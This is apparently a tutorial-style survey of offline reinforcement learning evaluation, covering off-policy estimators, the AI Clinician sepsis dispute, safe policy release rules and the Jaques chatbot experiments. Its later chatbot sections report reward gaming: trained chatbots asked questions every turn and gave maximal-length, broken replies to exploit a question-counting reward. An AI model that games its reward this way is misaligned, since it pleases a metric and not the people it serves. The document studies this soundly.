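Learned models simulate the new policy in an imitation of the environment. They were among the worst value-based methods in Voloshin and colleagues' benchmark but among the best on the easier tasks in DOPE. The networks used may partly explain this gap, since Fu and colleagues found that the model's design made a considerable difference.

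On the tasks where each did badly, the learned model gave all the policies similar values, while fitted Q evaluation severely overestimated poor policies. Overestimation is more dangerous for a company, because it might release a poor policy that has a high estimate. In the maze tasks with a four-legged robot, no estimator had a low error, and only importance sampling ranked policies consistently better than chance.

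### Newer estimators

Fitted Q evaluation, importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator are still the standard baselines for new methods. *STITCH-OPE* (2025) uses a generative model to stitch together trajectories for the policy under evaluation, and compares this method with all three baselines on D4RL tasks, using ten policies per task.

Fitted Q evaluation minimises squared errors, so a few huge rewards can pull its estimates far from the average. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) instead estimates the quantiles of the return, such as the median, and averages them. In 400 trials with rewards so heavy-tailed that their variance was infinite, all the quantile-based estimates stayed between -0.2 and 0.2, while a notable share of the squared-error estimates fell outside that range. The support chatbot has little to gain from this method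 because its scores always lie between -2 and 2.

Estimating the whole distribution could still help a company that cares about its worst conversations as well as its average. But *Distorted Distributional Policy Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Iwaki and Osogami, 2026) shows that the error in a quantile grows where outcomes are rare, so the extremes are harder to estimate. For the 720 fixes, if scores follow a bell curve, the standard error is about 0.023 for the median and 0.070 for the score that only 1% of users fall below. For the 80 escalations, the standard error for that 1% score would be about 0.21.

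None of these methods can supply evidence about refunds. Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues (2026), in *APRIL*, try to fill such gaps with information from outside the log. They ask language models to predict how a patient's measurements would have changed under a different treatment, then convert the predictions into rewards with a known formula. For single treatment decisions, adding these predictions significantly improved the estimates in most cases, but further predictions eventually stopped helping. They also provide a measure to indicate when this happens.

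A company could likewise use a language model to predict how users would have scored a refund. This would replace the value network's arbitrary guess with one based on general knowledge about customers. It would still be a guess, and if the model predicted scores for refunds that were too high, every estimator that used its predictions would carry the same error.

### The dispute over an AI policy for sepsis

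In 2018, a team led by Matthieu Komorowski published a treatment policy called the AI Clinician in *Nature Medicine*. It learned from hospital records how to treat sepsis, a condition in which an infection leads to organ damage. Every four hours, it recommended an amount of intravenous fluid and a dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Its reward depended on whether the patient survived for 90 days. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) notes that the team estimated the policy's value with weighted importance sampling.

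*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) had warned about this kind of evaluation six months earlier, and it shares three authors with the AI Clinician paper. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues trained a similar policy on the records of 19,275 patients. They sorted patients' conditions into 750 states and treatments into 25 dose combinations. Survival counted as +100 and death as -100. They randomly assigned 80% of the patients to training and 20% to testing, and repeated this 50 times.

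The plain estimators gave values that were wrong by many orders of magnitude. A learned model gave about 70, although even a policy that saved every patient would get only about 50 with stays of average length. The weighted estimators gave plausible values, but of the 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average had received the recommended treatment at every step and so had a non-zero weight. Those patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals compared with 13 for all patients.

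Choosing a policy closer to the doctors' own behaviour didn't help much. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment for each state matched only 167 of the 3,855 patients. The per-decision form couldn't help much either, because the only reward came at the end of the stay.

Weighted per-decision importance sampling rated a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above all the others, including the doctors' own. The only patients whose treatment matched this policy were those whose doctors had seen no need for either treatment, and they were less ill to begin with. Correct weights would make the few severely ill untreated patients represent all the severely ill patients. But if there are no such untreated patients, or if the 750 states don't fully record how ill someone is, the estimate describes mainly healthier people. Dividing by the sum of the weights then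 hides the absence of sicker patients.

The weighted doubly robust estimator gave the learned policy a higher value than the doctors' policy. Gottesman and colleagues noted that this estimator retains some of the learned model's overestimation, and the advantage disappeared when they used the weighted estimator without a model. They concluded that the results were too noisy to decide between the policies. They advised researchers to examine the distribution of the weights, report the effective sample size, and evaluate policies similar to what doctors already do.

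In early 2019, Jeter and colleagues published a critique of the AI Clinician. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a reply by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), reports that the critics built their own model from 5,366 patients who had received both treatments. In most of their runs, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors' policy. They argued that the same bias could explain the AI Clinician's high estimated value. They also questioned the data quality and the four-hour time steps, which they considered too long for a patient whose blood pressure is falling.

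Komorowski and colleagues replied that the no-drug result was misleading because only the healthiest patients match that policy. They denied that this affected the AI Clinician, arguing that a strong bias towards untreated patients would have made it mostly recommend no treatment. On average, it recommended higher doses of vasopressors than doctors had given. They also objected that the critics had used a different model and a small part of the original data, so the critique couldn't show whether the published results were reproducible.

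They also defended the policy's safety, noting that they had limited it to treatments doctors gave fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of doctors had chosen the recommended treatment. When they simulated the doctors' behaviour in the learned model, the predicted death rate was 22.47%, close to the actual 22.5%. They accepted that four-hour intervals were coarse and that weighted importance sampling and its confidence intervals may be biased. They wrote that the system was "nowhere near ready" to direct treatment and would first need testing on new patients.

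The reply answers some of the criticism well, because a policy that recommends more vasopressors clearly isn't the same as a no-drug policy. But this doesn't show that the patients whose treatment matched the policy were typical. They could still have been people with short stays or with signs of recovery that the records missed. The simulation doesn't settle this either, because it tested the model on the doctors' behaviour, which the data cover best.

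The effective sample size can collapse even when the policy is limited to fairly common treatments. If doctors had agreed with the policy half the time at each of 13 intervals, only about one patient in 8,000 would have matched it throughout. The effective sample size of 25 patients is for the policy that Gottesman and colleagues trained, not for the AI Clinician. But the two policies were similar enough that anyone relying on the AI Clinician's estimated value should want to see the effective sample size behind that estimate.

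Neither side of the dispute had the data to establish whether the AI Clinician would save lives. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) later used the system as the basis for studying how doctors respond to AI treatment recommendations, and *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) re-examined the length of the time steps.

The difficulty remains even with much larger datasets. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluated a policy for drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke, trained with conservative Q-learning on a registry of 129,000 patients. The evaluation covered 44,894 patients, but the effective sample size was 93.6, or 0.21%, and the largest weight was about $10^{15}$. The paper cites an effective sample size of 10% of the sample as a common minimum for a reliable estimate. That rule is only rough. "Ask, then escalate" reaches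 just 8%, but its 80 equally weighted conversations still give a fairly precise estimate.

The stroke study also compared fitted Q evaluation with a weighted doubly robust estimate, with weights capped at 10. The two differed by 0.055, more than the study's limit of 0.02. After an adjustment for confounding in the reward, the difference fell to 0.007, within the limit. Disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence because both estimates rely on a fitted value function, and capping the weights limits how far the doubly robust estimate can correct errors in that function.

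## Choosing among candidate policies and releasing one

A company rarely trains just one policy. It might run conservative Q-learning with four penalty weights and implicit Q-learning with four values of $\tau$, and repeat each setting with several random seeds. It then has dozens of candidate chatbots, each with an estimated value, and must decide which to release, if any.

### Why the winner's estimate is too high

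The highest estimate among the candidates is probably too high. Suppose there are 20 candidates, each truly worth 0.65, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the 20 estimates averages about 0.74, so a company that released that candidate would expect to beat the old chatbot's 0.636 by about 0.1 but would gain only 0.014. With 100 candidates, the highest estimate would average about 0.78. The maximum in Q-learning favors overestimated actions in the same way.

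Choosing the policy with the highest estimate does no harm when all the candidates are equally good. It can do harm when they differ in value and some estimates are less accurate than others. Errors tend to grow as a policy differs more from the logged behavior. Suppose ten candidates are close to the logged behavior, each with a true value of 0.65 and an estimation error with a standard deviation of 0.02. Another ten differ more from it, each with a true value of 0.45 and an error with a standard deviation of 0.2. One of the worse ten will have the highest estimate about 73% of the time.

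The company can remove the inflation by re-evaluating the winner on conversations it didn't use to train the candidates or choose among them. In the first example, the new estimate would average 0.65. But fresh conversations don't correct an error that every estimate shares, such as valuing refunds at 1.2.

### Ranking candidates from the log

Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well candidate policies can be ranked from a log. For each of several simulated robot tasks, they trained 256 policies, varying the algorithm, network size, learning rate and training time. They then ran every policy for 100 episodes to find its actual value.

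The three algorithms were behaviour cloning, critic-regularised regression and D4PG. Critic-regularised regression imitates logged actions, favouring those with high estimated values. D4PG, a relative of DDPG, trains the policy to choose actions with high estimated values, without constraining it to stay close to the logged actions.

The value estimates learned during training were too high on every task, and D4PG's were the furthest off. On tasks with a simulated humanoid, D4PG's policy looked best by these estimates but was actually the worst, so anyone who relied on them would have released it.

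Re-evaluating each policy with fitted Q evaluation reduced the overestimates and improved the ranking. The rank correlation with actual values was above 0.9 on most tasks for the two algorithms that keep their policies close to the logged data, but it remained low for D4PG on the humanoid tasks.

A company that can run a few live trials needs only a good shortlist of policies. For behaviour cloning and critic-regularised regression, the best of the five top-ranked policies was often almost as good as the best policy overall. Ranking policies by the value network's average training error worked badly, probably because that error depends more on the quality of the network than on the quality of the policy.

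These "actual values" came from simulators. Paine and colleagues explain that true values are hard to obtain for many policies on physical robots. Their results therefore show how accurate the rankings are when policies take unfamiliar actions, but not when users have changed since the log ended.

Fitted Q evaluation also has its own settings, such as network size, and Paine and colleagues left open how to choose them. *Hyperparameter Selection Methods for Fitted Q-Evaluation with Error Guarantee* (Miyaguchi, 2022) proposes four ways to choose them from the log, with bounds on the resulting error.

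### Tuning with simulated conversations

Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, take a different approach that needs no live trials at any stage. Their method, SOReL, works in four steps:

1. It trains several models of the environment on the log. Each is a plausible guess at what follows each action.
2. It adjusts the models' settings to minimise the sum of their prediction error and their disagreement, while keeping these two quantities roughly equal. An error much larger than the disagreement means that the models are confident and wrong.
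3. It trains policies in the simulated environments and keeps the settings whose policy has the highest median return.
4. It reports that median as the estimated value, and the spread of returns as a measure of uncertainty.

On HalfCheetah, SOReL's estimates missed the actual return by 120 points on average, compared with 470 for fitted Q evaluation. On Hopper, the average errors were 70 and 550. The HalfCheetah figures include only the log sizes at which error and disagreement were balanced. The researchers also built these logs to cover a wide range of behaviour, which many companies' logs don't.

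A companion method, TOReL, uses the simulated returns only to choose settings for other algorithms, such as implicit Q-learning. Its predictions had a strong and statistically significant correlation with actual returns on 18 of 28 tuning tasks. Fellows and colleagues compared it with older estimators on ten tasks. TOReL's predictions had a strong and significant correlation on six, fitted Q evaluation's on four, and importance sampling's on one. On four tasks, a tuner that tried settings in the real simulator needed 5,000 to 36,000 extra steps to match TOReL.

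For refunds, the company's only warning of an error would be disagreement among the models' predictions, because SOReL can measure prediction error only on logged steps. The predictions could agree and all be wrong, as with a pair of value networks.

### How many live trials a method needs

Some methods do well only after their users have tried many settings. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, measure this by asking how good the best policy would be, on average, if someone picked a few of the trained policies at random and tried them live. They applied this to published results for Hopper:

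| Method | 1 trial | 2 trials | 3 trials | 4 trials | 8 trials | 30 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning (3 settings) | 1,794 | 2,057 | 2,179 | | | |
| Conservative Q-learning (30 settings) | 1,773 | 1,954 | 2,072 | 2,161 | 2,391 | 2,832 |
| BCQ (12 settings) | 1,325 | 1,605 | 1,742 | 1,826 | 1,986 | |

Conservative Q-learning is far ahead if a benchmark reports only each method's best result, but someone with four trials or fewer would do slightly better with cloning, even though cloning had only three settings to try. Cloning was also competitive with few trials in simulated energy management, finance and industrial control, where Kurenkov and Kolesnikov gave every method the same number of settings.

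They also compared ways of choosing which policies to try. Picking at random sometimes matched or beat ranking by fitted Q evaluation, especially with few trials. Choosing the policies whose actions were closest to the logged ones often worked reasonably well, which fits Paine and colleagues' finding that such policies are easier to evaluate.

Live trials can also overestimate the winner's value. If the company tried 20 equally good chatbots on 50 users each, the standard error for each would be about 0.07, and the highest average would exceed the true value by about 0.13.

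### Releasing a policy only if its lower bound is high enough

*Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) argues that a high predicted value is not enough to justify releasing a policy, and that the developer should also find a lower bound that the policy's value will exceed with a stated level of confidence. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives a release rule based on such a bound. The company chooses a minimum acceptable value, such as the old chatbot's average, and an acceptable error rate $\delta$, such as 5%. It releases the new policy only if a $1-\delta$ confidence lower bound on the policy's value reaches the minimum.

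The simplest bound uses a t-test. With $m$ test conversations, an average of $\bar X$ and a standard deviation of $\hat\sigma$, the lower bound is

$$\bar X - t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt m},$$

where $t$ is about 1.65 for a large sample and a 5% error rate.

Testing many candidates on the same conversations undermines the guarantee. If 20 bad policies each had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 64%. Thomas and colleagues therefore use a fifth of the log to choose one candidate and the rest to test it once. Alternatively, the company could test all 20 with an error rate of 0.25% each, which keeps the total chance of passing a bad policy below 5%.

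For the support chatbot, 800 conversations remain for testing. Assuming they have the same proportions and average scores as the full log, applying the t-test to the conversations that match each policy gives these bounds:

| Candidate | Matching test conversations | Average score | Lower bound | At least 0.636? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask, then fix | 576 | 0.7 | 0.67 | Yes |
| Fix immediately | 160 | 0.5 | 0.43 | No |
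| Ask, then escalate | 64 | 0.4 | 0.30 | No |
| Ask, then refund | 0 | None | -2 | No |

The company should release "ask, then fix". That policy would pass even at the stricter error rate of 0.25%, because its lower bound of 0.64 is above the minimum of 0.636. The minimum is itself an estimate, so a careful company would also test the difference between the two policies. That difference is 0.064 in the full log, with a standard error of about 0.010.

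Matching whole conversations is practical only when they are short. Thomas and colleagues instead rescale each return to lie between 0 and 1, multiply it by its importance weight, and put a lower bound on the average. The choice of bound makes a large difference, even for "ask, then fix":

| Bound | Result with 800 test conversations | Approximate log size at which the bound reaches 0.636 |
|---|---|---|
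| t-test on matching conversations | 0.67 | 290 |
| t-test on weighted returns | 0.60 | 2,600 |
| Concentration inequality on weighted returns | 0.46 | 9,400 |

The concentration inequality makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, so it must allow for very bad results that happen to be missing from the log. Using either test on weighted returns, the company would keep its old chatbot, although the new one is better. A third option, the bootstrap, repeatedly draws new samples from the test data to estimate how much the average varies. It usually needs the least data, but its error rate is only approximate.

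Rescaling makes importance sampling safer for refunds, because its estimate of 0 for "ask, then refund" now corresponds to a user score of -2. A bound that relies on a value network or a learned model doesn't have this protection and could still be near 1.2.

The method of Thomas and colleagues never released a policy worse than the minimum in tests on a small grid and an advertising task that used real data from a large company. In Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a weak car must rock its way up a hill, it released one less than 0.6% of the time, below the 5% limit. The guarantee assumes that the environment stays as it was when the log was recorded.

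We can also choose the candidate with the highest lower bound, which applies pessimism to whole policies instead of single actions. Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2020) develop a bound for this purpose for single-step decisions in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*.

### Falling back on the old policy

If no candidate passes, the algorithm of Thomas and colleagues returns "No Solution Found" and the old policy stays in place. Methods that aim to do at least as well as the old policy, with high confidence, are called safe policy improvement.

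The fallback can also be a mixture of the old policy and a new one. Thomas and colleagues restrict the search to such mixtures when data are scarce. A half-and-half mixture of the old chatbot and "ask, then fix" would ask 90% of the time and offer a fix in 95% of visits to state B, earning about 0.67. With the concentration inequality, their method began releasing improvements in Mountain Car at 900 episodes, or at 400 when restricted to mixtures.

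Another version keeps the old probability for each action that has too few examples. If the company required 100 examples, the new chatbot would still escalate in 10% of visits to state B, because the log has only 80 escalations. It would never offer refunds, because the old chatbot never did. It could reassign the remaining probability freely, so it would always ask, and it would offer a fix in the other 90% of visits to B, also earning 0.67. If the company required only 50 examples, the chatbot could stop escalating and earn 0.7.

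### A small live trial

Every bound computed from the log is valid only if the old chatbot chose at random and users have not changed since. The company can check both assumptions with a randomised trial, in which it sends a small, random share of new users to the new chatbot and compares their scores with those of users who get the old one during the same period. If users have become harsher, the change affects both groups.

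A trial detects a large drop in scores much faster than a small improvement. If the company had believed the estimate of 1.2 and tried "ask, then refund" on ten users, their scores would have averaged about -1, with a standard error of 0.16. Their total score would have been about 16 points lower than with the old chatbot. But to have an 80% chance of confirming that "ask, then fix" beats the old chatbot by 0.064, the company would need about 770 conversations with each.

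Even then, the trial's standard error for the difference would be about 0.026, compared with 0.010 from the log. The trial is still worth running because it doesn't depend on the assumptions behind the log-based estimate.

The company can begin with 1% of users and expand in stages, with a rule for stopping if scores fall. Each extra check is another chance to approve a bad policy by luck, so with five checks it should allow an error rate of 1% at each. It also needs to keep monitoring after the trial, because a serious failure that happens once in 1,000 conversations has a 46% chance of not appearing in 770 conversations. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov acknowledge that their measure leaves out such risks, because it reflects only the best policy found and not the harm done by the others.

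### Training on live data after release

Conversations with the new chatbot provide evidence about the actions it tends to choose and the situations that result, which the old log covers least well. Thomas and colleagues tested a version of their method that releases a policy as soon as it passes, collects more episodes with it and searches again. After 200 episodes of Mountain Car, its average return was between 0.7 and 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the bound. When all 200 episodes came from the initial policy, the method reached about 0.6 with the same bounds.

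Repeating the process also adds to the risk of accepting at least one bad policy. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrects the original paper's figure for this risk, which can be as high as $k\delta$ over $k$ rounds. Ten rounds at $\delta = 5\%$ could therefore carry a risk of up to 50%.

Further training can make a policy worse, as it did for conservative Q-learning on the simulated robot hand. One possible reason is that pessimistic training leaves all the estimates too low. Suppose a heavy penalty had left a fix valued at -1.2 and a refund at -1.8. If the chatbot tried some refunds and users gave them -1, the estimate for refunds would rise above -1.2 and the chatbot would start to prefer refunds. It would go back to fixes only after more training had corrected the estimate for fixes too.

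Because the outcome is hard to predict, Bozkurt and colleagues keep several candidates under consideration. After each round of live training, they fit a straight line to the current candidate's recent results to forecast how good it could become. They switch when another candidate has a higher optimistic forecast. In their simulated robot tasks, this consistently beat committing to one candidate or dividing live training equally among them. But they aim only to find the best policy by the end, while a company also has to care about the users who talk to the other candidates during training.

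Old scores can also mislead a chatbot that learns from live scores. Suppose a product update lowers the average score for a fix from 0.7 to 0.1, while escalating still earns 0.4. A chatbot that pooled old and new scores would have to offer 720 more fixes before the pooled average for fixes fell to 0.4. If it used only live scores, it would estimate the average at about 0.1 after 50 fixes, with a standard error of 0.07.

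*Sample-Mean Anchored Thompson Sampling for Offline-to-Online Learning with Distribution Shift* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise for single-step decisions. It calculates three numbers for each action: the live average, a random draw from the values that the live data make plausible, and a similar draw based on old and new data together. The chatbot then picks the action with the highest median of the three. After 50 live fixes, the numbers for an action might be 0.1, 0.15 and 0.66. The median is 0.15, so the outdated scores behind the 0.66 don't inflate the estimate. When the old scores are still accurate, they make the estimates more precise.

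The company has to supply a limit on how much each action's average score may have changed since the log ended. Li and colleagues cite proofs that, without some knowledge of this kind, no method can always do better than learning from live data alone.

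## A live test with people: the 2019 chatbot experiments

Researchers usually test batch methods on simulated robots and video games, where a bad policy harms nobody, but Jaques and colleagues tested theirs on people. In their 2019 paper, which applied a KL penalty to chatbots, they trained several chatbots on the same log, each with a different method, and 90 people talked to the chatbots and rated them. *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020) reports a second test with a larger log.

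Levine and colleagues mention earlier batch-trained dialogue systems for booking flights and giving restaurant information. *Batch Policy Gradient Methods for Improving Neural Conversation Models*, from 2017, included a test on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. But most dialogue systems trained by reinforcement learning chose from a short list of actions suited to one task. The 2019 chatbots composed their own replies, and the people talking to them could type anything.

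### Conversation as a decision problem

Each word the chatbot writes is an action chosen from its vocabulary of 20,000 words, and the state includes the part of the reply already written. Once the reply is complete, the person answers, and a program calculates the reward from the exchange.

To gather the log, the team trained more than 40 dialogue models on film scripts and Reddit conversations and put them on a website for people to chat with. The 2019 log contained 14,232 pairs of a user's input and a model's response. If the responses averaged ten words, the log would hold about 142,000 word choices, or about seven for each word in the vocabulary, spread over every situation that came up. There are about $3 \times 10^{21}$ possible five-word replies, so the log can contain only a tiny fraction of what a chatbot might say.

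The models were recurrent networks, which read text in order and carry a summary forward. They kept only the last five utterances, so they could not distinguish conversations that differed only before those five.

### Rewards from what users typed

Users could vote each response up or down, but they cast too few votes to train on. Jaques and colleagues therefore calculated rewards from the text itself and called them implicit rewards.

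| Reward | How the program measures it | Can the chatbot earn it without pleasing the user? |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | A model trained on tweets predicts which of 64 emojis fit the user's answer | No |
| Laughter | It counts strings such as "ha" and "lol" in the user's answer | No |
| Engagement | It counts the turns in the conversation and the words the user types | No |
| Similarity | It compares the meaning of the reply with what the user just said | Yes, by echoing the user |
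| Questions | It gives half a point for a question word and half for a question mark | Yes |

The last column is my own reading. Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues (2019) found evidence that such measures track good conversation. In *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems*, they compared the 100 best-rated conversations on the same platform with the 100 worst. In the best ones, users typed more and sounded more positive, and the chatbot's replies were closer in meaning to what users had said. A weighted mix of these measures, calculated on conversations each model held with itself, correlated above 0.7 with people's ratings of the models.

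That correlation came from models that nobody had trained to score well on the mix. Ghandeharioun and colleagues advised taking precautions when optimising the mix directly, such as calculating it on conversations with a separate, fixed model. They expected it to be harder to exploit than any single measure, because its parts conflict.

### The methods

All the trained chatbots started from a pretrained dialogue model and learned from the same log. They differed in how they dealt with words the log didn't support:

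- Batch Q-learning had no protection. Its target used the highest estimate among all 20,000 words.
- A second version of batch Q-learning replaced each estimate in the target with a lower one, using dropout.
- Discrete BCQ sampled words from the pretrained model and chose the sampled word with the highest Q-value.
- Two versions had a KL penalty towards the pretrained model, one with ordinary Q-learning and one with Ψ-learning, which uses a soft maximum.

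Dropout switches off a random part of a neural network each time the network runs. Running it several times therefore gives several estimates, which should vary more for unfamiliar words. The method uses the lowest estimate, and the 2020 experiments used five runs.

This is a fairly weak form of pessimism. If the estimates follow a bell curve, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below their mean. Suppose the support chatbot's network valued a refund at 1.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between runs. The target would use about 0.97, still above the 0.7 for a fix. The standard deviation would have to exceed 0.43 for the fix to look better.

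### What people thought of the chatbots

The 90 raters gave 718 sets of ratings. They scored each chatbot from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy, so the total could range from 5 to 35. The votes column shows how far each chatbot's up and down votes were from the average, in standard deviations. The 2020 paper reprints these results and adds the pretrained model.

| Chatbot | Quality | Fluency | Diversity | Relatedness | Empathy | Total | Votes |
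|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 3.11 | 4.34 | 4.66 | 3.02 | 3.45 | 18.59 ± 1.76 | 0.19 |
| Batch Q-learning | 1.87 | 2.36 | 2.20 | 1.91 | 2.58 | 11.91 ± 1.58 | -0.16 |
| Batch Q-learning with dropout | 1.85 | 2.46 | 2.46 | 1.98 | 2.34 | 11.07 ± 1.82 | -0.07 |
| Discrete BCQ | 1.64 | 1.87 | 3.13 | 1.84 | 2.09 | 10.58 ± 1.55 | -0.23 |
| KL penalty, Q-learning | 2.38 | 3.24 | 3.42 | 2.38 | 2.56 | 13.98 ± 1.81 | 0.02 |
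| KL penalty, Ψ-learning | 2.33 | 3.73 | 2.82 | 2.31 | 3.47 | 14.67 ± 1.82 | 0.13 |

The total of 11.91 for batch Q-learning is probably a misprint. The five ratings in that row add up to 10.92, while in every other row the sum is within 0.02 of the printed total. If the total is 10.92, all three methods without a KL penalty score about the same.

The KL penalty helped. The better of the two KL chatbots beat discrete BCQ by 4.1 points and batch Q-learning by 2.8, or 3.8 with the correction. With about 45 ratings per chatbot, each difference has a margin of error of about 2.4. This assumes the ratings are independent, although each person rated about eight chatbots. The two KL versions scored too closely to tell which was better.

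But no chatbot trained with reinforcement learning was rated as highly as the pretrained model. The 2019 paper acknowledges this in a footnote about the quality ratings, and the table shows that the best of these chatbots scored nearly four points lower. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because Ghandeharioun and colleagues had separately collected ratings for a model of the same design trained on Reddit, and those add up to 18.16.

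### How the chatbots without a KL penalty failed

The chatbot trained by plain batch Q-learning asked a question at every turn and made every reply the maximum length. It also used broken phrases that weren't in the log, such as "where did you say to me?" A KL-penalised chatbot wished its user a great day. During training, the policies without a penalty quickly moved away from the pretrained model and kept moving farther away.

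Discrete BCQ had the lowest fluency rating of all, but its diversity rating was well above that of batch Q-learning. Jaques and colleagues explain that BCQ chooses only from words sampled from the pretrained model, but that this model is not used directly to train its Q-network. As training goes on, the network's estimates for ordinary language become unrealistic, so BCQ picks odd words from the sample, and its replies look diverse because they are close to random.

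Choosing the highest estimate at every word makes this much worse. Suppose that at each word, the pretrained model gives a combined 1% probability to words that would ruin the sentence, and the Q-network wrongly gives those words the highest estimates. If the chatbot sampled from the pretrained model alone, about 14% of its 15-word replies would contain such a word. If it drew ten samples for each word and kept the one with the highest estimate, about 78% of them would contain one.

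The poor result may reflect flaws in this version of BCQ more than in the idea behind it. Fujimoto and colleagues called this version naïve, although the 2020 paper thanks Scott Fujimoto for approving the algorithm. Their own discrete version drops improbable actions from the training target as well as from the policy, so an improbable word with a greatly overestimated value would not affect the values of the words before it. It greatly outperformed KL control on Atari games, but the KL penalty's reference policy there was a model trained on the log itself, so KL control lacked the benefit of a pretrained language model.

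### What changed in 2020

After the team removed profanities, one-character responses and invalid inputs, the second experiment used 45,179 pairs, about three times as many as the first. Eighty people gave 600 sets of ratings, after at least six turns with each chatbot. The pretrained model was simpler and lacked the extra training in sentiment and meaning that the 2019 model had received.

The team also chose the rewards more carefully. They calculated 30 candidate rewards and kept those that were higher for responses users had voted up, which ruled out conversation length. The final reward had eight parts, including new ones for avoiding repetition.

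| Chatbot | Diversity | Total | Votes | Users' reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 4.05 | 16.03 ± 1.93 | 0.27 | -0.04 |
| Batch Q-learning | 1.15 | 8.70 ± 0.97 | -0.16 | 0.01 |
| Batch Q-learning with dropout | 1.60 | 9.38 ± 1.31 | -0.21 | -0.12 |
| Discrete BCQ | 3.22 | 10.17 ± 1.29 | -0.07 | -0.20 |
| KL penalty, Q-learning | 2.65 | 12.18 ± 1.59 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| KL penalty, Ψ-learning | 2.30 | 11.30 ± 1.63 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

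The last column combines the rewards that depend on how users responded, such as laughter and positive sentiment, again in standard deviations from the average.

The KL chatbots again came first among the trained ones. As a group, they scored significantly higher than discrete BCQ and the two versions of batch Q-learning. The order within each group changed, which fits the wide margins of error. Discrete BCQ now scored above batch Q-learning, and KL with Q-learning scored above KL with Ψ-learning. Dropout alone still made little difference. According to the 2020 paper, it modestly improved fluency, but in this experiment the fluency rating fell from 2.85 to 2.15.

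Tripling the data did not close the gap to the pretrained model. The best of the trained chatbots was 3.9 points behind in both experiments, although the experiments are only roughly comparable because they used different rewards and starting models.

### Wrong estimates or a bad reward

The unpenalised chatbots could have failed for either of two reasons. The network may have overestimated the reward for unfamiliar sequences of words, in which case the chatbots would receive less reward than predicted. Or the estimates may have been right but the reward function a poor measure of what people like, in which case the chatbots would receive the predicted reward and people would still dislike them.

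The constant questions look like the result of a bad reward. "Where did you say to me?" earns the full point because it contains a question word and a question mark. Even a perfectly accurate Q-network would learn to ask questions constantly if nothing else in the reward outweighed that point.

The long replies look more like the result of wrong estimates, because no part of the reward increases with the length of the chatbot's own reply. A long reply gets no more reward for its question than a short one, although Jaques and colleagues describe the maximum length as part of exploiting the question reward. To end a reply, the network has to rate the end marker above every other word. If the errors for 20,000 words were independent, the largest would average about four standard deviations, so the network would usually rate some other word above the end marker.

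The broken phrases could come from either fault. The network may have overestimated their value, but the reward didn't check grammar, so it may also have failed to penalize them.

Compounding probably wasn't the main source of error, because the 2020 chatbots used a discount factor of 0.5, which makes inherited errors fade quickly. With an error of 0.1 per round, the bound is 0.2, compared with 10 at a discount factor of 0.99. Choosing the maximum from 20,000 noisy estimates could cause large errors even without compounding.

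Comparing chatbots with and without a KL penalty can't separate the two faults, because the penalty limits both. Suppose the pretrained model asks a question in 30% of its replies, and the only reward is one point for a question. With the 2020 setting of $c = 2$, that point can multiply the odds of a question by at most $e^{1/2} \approx 1.65$. Ignoring later turns, even a chatbot with perfect value estimates would ask a question in about 41% of its replies, instead of in all of them as it would without the penalty.

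To separate the faults, the team could have compared each chatbot's predicted reward with its actual reward in live conversations. The tables give only live results, but two other comparisons provide some evidence.

The 2020 paper also tested the methods on two standard control tasks, including balancing a pole on a moving cart. In these tasks the reward is the real goal, so only wrong estimates can cause failure. Batch Q-learning failed when the log contained only expert behaviour, as it had on Hopper. On the cart task, the team's full method, which combines the KL penalty with dropout, consistently beat batch Q-learning, discrete BCQ, imitation and the policy that had produced the log. This is good evidence that the method reduces the harm from wrong estimates, although the cart task has only two actions, compared with the chatbot's 20,000.

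The other comparison is between the KL chatbots and the pretrained model. In 2020 the Ψ-learning chatbot drew better reactions from users than the pretrained model did (0.25 against -0.04), yet its rating was almost five points lower. Those reactions came from real conversations, so overestimated values can't explain them. The chatbot did better on part of what it was trained for but was still worse at what people wanted, which suggests the reward was the problem. This is plausible because, by my count, only 20% of the total reward weight depended on the user's reaction. The rest went to things the chatbot could do alone, such as asking questions, sounding positive and echoing the user.

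But the reward doesn't explain everything either. The pretrained model and the KL chatbots differed most in diversity, and the trained chatbots did repeat themselves more in the transcripts. Avoiding repetition made up 30% of the reward's weighting, so they did worse than the pretrained model at something they were trained to do. Jaques and colleagues suspect that the log was too small, and that the chatbots settled on a narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards in it.

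They also trained KL chatbots on one reward at a time. Every one had a higher average total than the 11.30 of the Ψ-learning chatbot trained on the full mix:

| Only reward | Total rating |
|---|---|
| Avoiding repetition | 15.48 |
| Word overlap with the user | 14.60 |
| Users' votes | 14.53 |
| Users' sentiment | 14.40 |
| Users' laughter | 14.28 |
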